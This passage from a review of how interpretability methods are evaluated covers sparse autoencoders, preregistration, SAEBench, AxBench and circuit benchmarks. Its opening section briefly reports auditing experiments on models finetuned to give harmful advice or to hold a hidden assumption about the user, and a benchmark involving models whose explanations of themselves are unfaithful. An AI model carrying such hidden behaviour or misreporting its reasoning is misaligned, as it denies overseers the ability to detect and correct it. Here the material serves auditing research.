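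A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour differs between the two replies, and its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis is right about which model shows the behaviour. The two measures can differ widely. One hypothesis about a model that gave harmful advice had 100% accuracy but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Three language models also rated how interesting and abstract each hypothesis was.

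The first experiment compared an ordinary model with a copy finetuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that the copy gave harmful advice, but only the baseline revealed that its replies were also far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In the second experiment, the finetuned model secretly assumed that its user was a woman, and neither method detected this. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption hardly ever showed in the replies, so no method that reads only replies could have detected it on those prompts.

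The third experiment, which had no planted behaviour, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The baseline described this as organising information in tables, while the SAE method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

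Across the three experiments, the methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest, but the baseline's hypotheses were more abstract. The measures do not capture real differences that both methods missed. The SAE also analyzed only the models' replies, not the models' activations, so the comparison does not show whether access to a model's internals would help. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark that compares such access with a black-box baseline on the same budget. Black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the model explained itself faithfully, but it did not always do so when the model's explanations were not faithful.

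### What the discovery reply predicts

Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts. They include familiar ideas, such as surprise, as long as nobody knew beforehand that the idea was the one that mattered. In one of their examples, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Using methods closely related to SAEs, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the first line was complete. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme before it wrote the second line, and further experiments that changed the activations supported this. The discovery is striking, but it comes from a case study that made no comparison with another method. The other main example, a test of hypothesis generation, did include baselines, and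 the SAE method beat them.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction to reconcile the failures and the successes after both were known. In Dellsén's terms, the distinction accommodates those results. It would earn credit as a prediction only if SAEs gave uplift on new discovery tasks. Finding something interesting would not be enough, because a simpler method might find it too.

The negative studies already include some discovery tasks. DeepMind's researchers had not set out to detect question marks, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not know beforehand that full stops gave away the AI-written text. SAEs succeeded both times, which is consistent with the reply, but simpler methods matched them in the cases Kantamneni and colleagues checked. Model diffing is an even clearer example of a discovery task, because Peng and colleagues themselves cite Jiang and colleagues' method as a promising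 use of SAEs for discovery. Kempf and colleagues' comparison, which appeared after the reply, found roughly equal performance. A near-tie on one such task doesn't refute the reply, but it is evidence against SAEs having a general advantage in discovery.

Three of the same researchers, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), have since made riskier predictions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the concept directions SAEs look for really exist, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of these directions, beginning with the most common. A sceptic would have expected different results, because many researchers believed that SAE features are unstable and that a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

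They tested the theory on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%. In some cases, SAEs recovered broad features less well as the dictionary grew and then better again at larger sizes, as the theory predicts.

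These results make SAE features look more stable than many critics thought, but they don't show that the features are more useful than a baseline for any task. The prediction that "many" features would persist has no stated threshold, so it is unclear what percentage would have counted as failure.

### Forecasts about Anthropic's next paper

The researcher Stephen Casper has long criticised interpretability for its lack of practical results. On 5 May 2024 he published ten quantified forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month. Their wording survives on the page for the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

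| Forecast about the paper | Probability | Happened, by Casper's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finetuning through SAE features that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| An SAE that removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
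| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting anomalies from the SAE's errors | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs SAE features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) scored the paper against these numbers. For an event he had given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it happened and lost p if it didn't. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven misses lost 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper fell short of expectations, and criticised Anthropic for relying on hand-picked examples without showing that SAEs compete with other methods.

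The score is the number of events that happened, three, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. If the ten events were independent, chance alone would typically move that difference by about one point in either direction, so −0.74 is weak evidence of disappointment. Casper's forecasts were accurate, in that the events that happened were exactly the ones he thought likely. The average squared error of his probabilities was about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But the first three events had already occurred in earlier research, so those were easy to forecast.

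Casper's forecasts have several properties of a good test, since he made them publicly and gave a probability for each event. However, he also scored them himself, and some items required judgement. For example, he counted Anthropic's work on safety-related features as a useful demonstration but not as a fix for harmful behaviour, because the researchers had not compared it with an alternative. More importantly, he was predicting what a company would publish, so the lack of anomaly detection results in the paper doesn't show that SAEs are bad at it. The team may never have tried it, or may have kept the result for another paper.

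The Manifold question depended less on one paper. It would resolve "yes" if anyone publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Three had already been achieved, so five of the remaining seven had to follow within a year. The question resolved "no" after its creator invited objections. But few people would have expected five such advances in a year, so this result is also weak evidence about SAEs.

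Researchers have also forecast the results of their own experiments. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, by TurnTrout, describes a team that studied a neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. Each member recorded predictions during the project, partly to avoid hindsight bias, and the team invited readers to make their own before the results appeared.

### Preregistration and its substitutes

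No research group appears to have used a public registry to preregister a comparison between an interpretability method and a simpler baseline. Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Kempf and colleagues all relied on other safeguards, most importantly held-out data.

Held-out data shows whether a probe or a hypothesis works on examples not used to create it, but it doesn't constrain the researchers' choice of tasks, baselines or analyses. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, had gathered their datasets for other purposes and discarded some. The identifying numbers run from 5 to 163, but only 113 datasets remain. There is no sign that they dropped any to hurt SAEs, but a list registered beforehand would have let readers check. They also used average test scores to decide which SAEs to study, which if anything favoured the SAEs and so makes their negative result more convincing.

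Declared criteria are another partial substitute for preregistration. Smith and colleagues explain what they had expected and why, but they do so in the same post that reports the results. The lack of a timestamp matters less than usual here because the prediction failed, and researchers who invent a prediction afterwards would normally invent one that succeeded. A defender who responds with a new account of what SAEs are for can't make that argument, and has more to gain from registering the next prediction.

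Preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tried a more formal approach in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers assessed proposed experiments before the authors had results. Accepted authors then ran the experiments and reported what happened. This removes the temptation to publish only successes, because reviewers have already made their decision.

The closest example in interpretability is a study of how researchers grade explanations of SAE features. In one common method, a language model reads an explanation and a piece of text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well someone could do this without reading the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, 91.3% of the examples that activate a feature have the token with the strongest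 activation exactly in the centre. Chen's rule of answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

The site does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. If the marks on the negative examples were actually at random positions, the rule's score falls to 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically clear. But a second rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens, is unaffected by their positions and still scored 0.969. High scores therefore don't prove that the language models read the explanations, though they may well have.

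Chen wrote down decision rules for the main analyses in advance and labels the analyses that came later. One registered test, which covered only one scoring model, did not show that such cues change which features receive the best scores. Chen reports this result alongside the more dramatic findings.

Other recent work keeps similar records. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which uses probes to look for intermediate values in a model's activations, labels every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that the thresholds were fixed before the run. Other labels mark exploratory work, pilot runs, and analyses that were added later but whose rule was written before the result. In one registered test, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, short of the 8.25-point threshold, so the result was recorded as unclear. Without the threshold, the same rise could easily have been presented as a success.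 *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for using such thresholds throughout interpretability, because they prevent an author from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, would require researchers to register a prediction about a mechanism before generating the test data, and then to test it blind on held-out models.

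Researchers use "preregistered" to mean different things. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, it means a local file with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash shows that the file is unchanged, but if the hash stays in the researchers' own records, outsiders have to trust them about the date.

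A public registry such as the Open Science Framework records when a plan was registered and makes abandoned plans harder to hide. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, has an entry there dated 9 May 2026. The entry lists four hypotheses and the statistical tests, and discloses that some accuracy figures for one model were already known. The authors later missed a target for agreement between raters and said so. The computing for the whole study cost less than five dollars, so researchers with small budgets can also register a comparison between an SAE and a linear probe.

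## Shared benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

To test the reply that SAEs are immature, researchers need a way of scoring SAEs that stays fixed as SAEs change. In early 2025, two teams published shared benchmarks that provide this. SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, while AxBench compares them with rival methods such as prompting.

### What SAEBench measures

Until then, researchers judged new SAE designs mainly by reconstruction and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues, who built SAEBench, thought these measures could hide serious faults, such as feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on a text about pigs, but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by narrowing the first to "mammals except pigs". Training favours this change because the SAE becomes sparser and reconstructs the input equally well, but anyone who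 relies on the mammal feature will now miss the pigs. The gaps can also be arbitrary. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no visible reason.

SAEBench therefore keeps reconstruction as only one of eight measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
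| Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model can guess, from a written description of a feature, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a labelled concept from one, two or five features |
| Feature absorption | How much of a concept, such as "starts with S", has moved out of its main features into others |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing some features lowers accuracy on dangerous biology questions without harming other subjects |
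| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms the classifier for that category and no other |

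SCR is close to the test that Marks wanted for SAEs, and Marks is one of SAEBench's authors. It uses short biographies labelled by profession and gender. The accuracies in this example are invented, but the steps are the real ones:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
2. Test it on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions. Its accuracy is 65%.
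3. Train a separate probe to detect gender, and find the 20 SAE features that contribute most to it.
4. Set those features to zero and run the original classifier again, without retraining it. Its accuracy on the balanced set is now 77%.
5. Train another classifier directly on profession, without the misleading link to gender. Its accuracy is 95%, which serves as the ceiling.

SCR score = (0.77 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.40

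Deleting the features closed 40% of the gap. If the SAE had mixed gender and profession in the same features, deleting them would have removed useful information too, and the score would have been lower or even negative.

The third step uses gender labels to pick the features, whereas Marks had in mind a person reading them. Karvonen and colleagues did this to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language-model judge, and checked that the selected features matched the intended concepts. A high SCR score is therefore evidence that the SAE separates gender from profession. It doesn't show whether someone without labels could have found the right features, or whether another way of removing gender would work better for someone with labels. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

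### The Matryoshka result

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. Like an ordinary SAE, it is trained to reconstruct the activation from its whole dictionary, but it also has to do so from, say, its first 2,000 features alone and again from its first 8,000. Training minimizes the sum of these errors. A small group of features can only reconstruct the activation well if they represent broad concepts, so turning a "mammals" feature into "mammals except pigs" reduces the training error less than it would in an ordinary SAE.

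On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 features active at a time, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, including SCR, absorption and RAVEL. On SCR and absorption, they led other designs by about 30% to 40%. Most designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, whereas Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR. But they reconstructed activations slightly less well than two simpler designs, TopK and BatchTopK, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected them.

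This gives the immaturity reply some support, since a change of design greatly improved something people want from SAEs. But the lead often disappeared when more than 200 features were active, and the SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model of that size represents gender and profession too weakly for the test to work. The lead is also only over other SAEs, so it doesn't show how SAEs compare with simpler methods.

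### How AxBench compares SAEs with other methods

AxBench measures that gap. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, so each one supposedly had a matching feature. The 144 training examples for each concept combined texts that a language model wrote to express it with texts that don't express it.

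In the detection task, each method has to recognise new texts that express the concept. Some of the negative examples are deliberately hard and use a related word in a different sense, as a text about a river bank would for the concept of banking. In the steering task, the model answers an ordinary instruction while the method pushes it to bring in the concept. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

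score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating "baseball" over and over or by writing a good answer that never mentions it. Each concept comes with ten instructions, five for choosing how strongly to steer and five for the final score.

These are the averages over both models:

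| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

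Difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods, averages the activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It clearly beat SAEs on both tasks. ReFT-r1 did even better at steering, but Wu and colleagues invented it, so its place near the top deserves more caution than that of the older methods.

SAEs were at a disadvantage in detection because they relied on published labels, while the other methods were trained on examples. When the researchers used the same examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed most of the gap, though a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Selecting features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues thought poor labels partly explained the SAEs' results, because the automated labels often describe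 single words and miss broader ideas.

### The reply that researchers had picked the wrong features

Arad and colleagues instead blamed the habit of choosing features by the texts that activate them. To make this testable, they defined an output score, which rates a feature by its effect on what the model writes. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly. They then take the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours and find the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions:

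output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The score is close to 1 if, after steering, the model is nearly certain to produce a word the feature is supposed to promote. The feature for hair, which steered well, scores 0.81, while the feature that responds to "primary", which did not steer well, scores 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues make the falsifiable claim that features with high output scores steer better. In their first test, they discarded low-scoring features and counted how many of the 20 favoured tokens appeared in each generated text. The average rose from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a better test, because a judge decides whether the answer includes the concept,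 and critics of SAEs designed the task.

The retest on AxBench used two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without discarding features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
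| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they discarded any features. They sampled new instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, where AxBench uses an OpenAI model. Under these conditions, the SAEs scored well above AxBench's figures even without selection. Selection then raised those scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The other methods might also have scored higher under the new conditions, but the comparison uses their original AxBench scores. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that SAEs overtook ReFT-r1 at layer 31, where even the unselected features almost matched it.

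The averages also cover different concepts, because the rival methods had to steer towards all 500 and the selected SAEs only towards those whose feature passed the threshold. In an earlier sample of features from every layer, a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of them. A user who wants one of the excluded concepts gets a useful warning from the rule but no way to steer towards that concept.

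The selection rule was only partly fixed before the test. Its formula uses nothing from AxBench, so the researchers could not have fitted it to the benchmark's concepts, and it clearly implies which features should do better. However, they tried four thresholds on the benchmark and based their main claim on the strictest. At layer 20, the scores were 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546 as the threshold rose, so a different choice would have supported a much weaker claim. They could have avoided this problem by choosing the threshold on half of the concepts and reporting results for the other half.

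Jørgensen and Hansen were stricter about this in a second retest in 2026. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They tuned the procedure on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums, then also tested it on another layer and four more forums. With features and labels chosen this way, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA on several forums, though prompting still worked better. The output score added only a little. When the researchers reran 100 random features with their published labels, the results were close to AxBench's, which suggests that the original low scores were not due to chance.

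This retest also favoured SAEs in its choice of concepts, because it used the best matches between features and tags, up to 50 per forum. It measures how well SAEs can steer towards concepts they represent clearly, whereas AxBench tested concepts from a published list. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler.

The reply about selection therefore has some support. It led to a rule that takes little compute and improves steering on a benchmark designed by critics, and to a second study that found much better performance with partly held-out tests. SAEs did not match prompting in either retest, and researchers have not settled how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is still not the best method, and that features pointing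 in a similar direction to a probe can steer about equally well.

### An audit of the benchmark

All of this assumes that the scores measure what they are supposed to. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to build. The audit requires five things of a measure:

- It should rise with the true quality of the SAE, where someone knows that quality.
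- It should rise as the SAE trains.
- It should barely change when someone reruns it on the same SAE with a different random seed.
- It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates during training.
- It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that ought not to matter, such as the number of features deleted.

The audit also used artificial data so that it would have SAEs of known quality. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a program that generates activations from a known dictionary of 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 34 of these directions, each multiplied by some strength, plus a constant. Some features are common and others rare. About two thirds of them form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as a golden retriever must also be a dog.

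Chanin trained 35 SAEs on such data, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 features and was trained only on the activations. Chanin then matched the learned directions to the true ones and used their average similarity as the main measure of quality. Finally, Chanin ran artificial versions of the benchmark tasks and compared the benchmark ranking of the SAEs with the ranking by quality. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

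For concepts involving features the SAEs were large enough to learn, sparse probing scores had correlations with SAE quality between +0.48 and +0.87. SCR scores had a correlation of +0.65 when the test deleted ten features but −0.64 when it deleted 500, so better SAEs usually scored worse with 500 deletions. Even with ten deletions, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores with ten deletions were unrelated to quality.

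SCR and TPP also gave strange results on real SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. With 500 deletions, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten deletions, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

The audit covers six evaluations. One of them, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study instead of the original five.

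| Evaluation | Variation between reruns | Correlation with true quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | Not reported separately | Most reliable |
| Sparse probing | 0.3% to 1.2% | +0.48 to +0.87 | Usable |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.2% | Impossible to test | Usable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Impossible to test | Usable, but weak at telling SAEs apart |
| SCR | 3% to 6% | +0.65 to −0.64 | Avoid |
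| TPP | 3% to 39% | About 0 with ten deletions | Avoid |

RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so they can't be used with the artificial features. Results for those features rest on the other tests, and these results might be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

Similar SAEs were hard to distinguish even with the better measures. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each with different random seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The others were two versions of sae-probes and the main RAVEL score. On several of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. This is a problem for the immaturity reply, because most new SAE designs make only small changes to earlier ones. If SAEs are slowly improving, much of SAEBench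 may be unable to detect it.

The Matryoshka result relied partly on SCR and TPP, but it probably still holds. Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 features in their main SCR results, and at that setting the audit still found that SCR correlated positively with quality on the standard artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL and sparse probing, which did better in the audit, and on absorption, which the audit left out because that metric tests for one specific fault. More importantly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern on data whose true features they knew. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best despite poor reconstruction.

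That finding may depend on the hierarchy among the features in the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features with no such structure. When some features were much more common than others, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the difference.

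Both sets of artificial data are built so that activations are sums of a few concept directions, which is the central assumption behind SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat success on theirs as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

### Trained SAEs against random ones

A benchmark score means little if an SAE can get it without learning much. To test whether this happens, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions. In another, they froze the encoder's weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

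The gaps between these SAEs and fully trained ones were small:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen directions are only partly random. Each can turn by about 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Training also doesn't constrain the encoder. The result therefore shows that an SAE can score almost as well as a fully trained one when its directions are, at best, rough approximations of the concepts, but it doesn't show that random features are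 as good as trained ones.

Chanin used harsher controls on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One control left each feature active on the same texts as before but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction. The other replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the usual number of features active.

| Evaluation | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
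|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten deletions | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten deletions | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse on every measure, so training matters. But it still scored about 0.74 on the probing tasks, which a reader could easily mistake for modest success. Shuffling the directions ruins an SAE's reconstructions and makes its features useless for steering, yet it left both probing scores and the interpretability score unchanged. These measures, which include the most reliable one in the audit, depend only on when each feature is active, so they don't test the half of the SAE that contains the directions. SCR and TPP, the two evaluations that Chanin advises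 against, did detect the damage.

In another SAEBench control, Karvonen and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B that still had its random initial weights, and so had learned nothing about language. The interpretability scores were only slightly lower than for the fully trained model, and the TPP scores were higher. SAEBench warns against reading much into the TPP result, since classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the untrained model. Sparse probing and SCR scores were clearly higher for the trained model.

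### What a higher score can predict

Chanin estimates that a difference between two SAEs of more than 0.008 on sae-probes with five features is unlikely to be noise, so a lead of 0.02 would probably appear again in a rerun. For SCR with ten deletions, the threshold is 0.031, so a lead of 0.02 could easily disappear in a rerun. These thresholds are for comparing two particular SAEs. To show that one design is better than another, researchers also have to train each design several times, because the result can depend on the training seed.

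A reliable rise in a probing score also gives some reason to expect the new SAE to represent similar labelled concepts better with a few features. It doesn't imply that the SAE will beat an ordinary linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs on the same 113 datasets that make sae-probes reliable.

A method that works well for one task may not work well for another. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but were worse than SAEs at steering. Anyone who expects a new SAE to be good for steering would therefore have to predict a steering score, preferably choosing the features, judge and threshold beforehand.

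The largest gap is in testing discovery, which Peng and colleagues regard as the main purpose of SAEs. SAEBench's supervised measures start from concepts that are already labelled, and AxBench starts from a list of concepts. Neither benchmark tests whether an SAE helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

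## Shared benchmarks for circuits and causal variables

SAEBench scores only SAEs, and AxBench covers only detection and steering. Until 2025, circuit researchers often tested each new method on their own tasks and measures, which made it hard to tell whether methods were improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its first track tests methods that find circuits, and its second tests methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one when adding.

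Both tracks use four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
- **Arithmetic:** adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- **Multiple choice:** picking the letter of an answer that the prompt has already given, such as the colour of a box
- **ARC:** multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a harder set

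Researchers had studied the first two tasks for years. Mueller and colleagues added the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, so nobody could have tuned a method to them. The second track also uses RAVEL, the test in which a method must change one fact about a city. SAEBench includes RAVEL too.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small one trained to contain a known circuit. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which differ from it in a chosen way. Anyone can download the training, validation and public test data, but researchers have to upload their circuits or features to get a score on the private test set.

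### Measuring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a prompt and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt. If the circuit does the task, the answer should hardly change.

Suppose the right answer to a question is D, and the right answer to its counterfactual is B. Let m be the model's logit for D minus its logit for B, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The circuit's faithfulness is

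f = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(full) − m(ablated))

where "full" is the untouched model and "ablated" is the model with every component overwritten. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for the ablated one and 2 for the circuit, then f = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The circuit recovers three quarters of the difference.

Faithfulness depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. MIB therefore measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. This invented example uses four sizes:

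| Share of connections kept | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

For method B, the CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1.1. Its circuit at 60% favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it omits components that favour the wrong one. This raises the CPR, which suits someone looking for the parts that help with a task, but it also raises the CMD, because the circuit behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

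### Which methods found the best circuits

Finding a circuit by patching each connection separately and keeping those that matter most is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, so the estimates can be poor for larger changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original and the counterfactual.

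The version of EAP-IG that varies the model's inputs did best on average on both measures. For IOI in Llama, its CMD was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.22, slightly worse than plain EAP's 0.18. Methods that select whole components did worse on most tasks, partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections.

High faithfulness doesn't prove that a method has found the right connections. To check that, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, builds such models by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, the usual kind of language model. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of small transformers trained to implement chosen circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a model this way for IOI and scored each method on how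 well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
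| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Patching each connection separately had the best CMD in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this might be because they ran it on fewer examples, or because it misses effects that several connections have together. EAP did far worse on CMD but slightly better on the known circuit when the replacement activations were averages. Methods that use counterfactual activations have an advantage on CMD because MIB's test uses them. One small model is not enough to overturn the ranking, but it shows that a method can score well on CMD for reasons other than finding the true circuit.

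### Interchange interventions

In the second track, researchers start with a guess at the algorithm the model follows. For addition, they guess that the model computes whether to carry a one and uses that to get the tens digit. To test the guess, they make the same change to the algorithm and the model.

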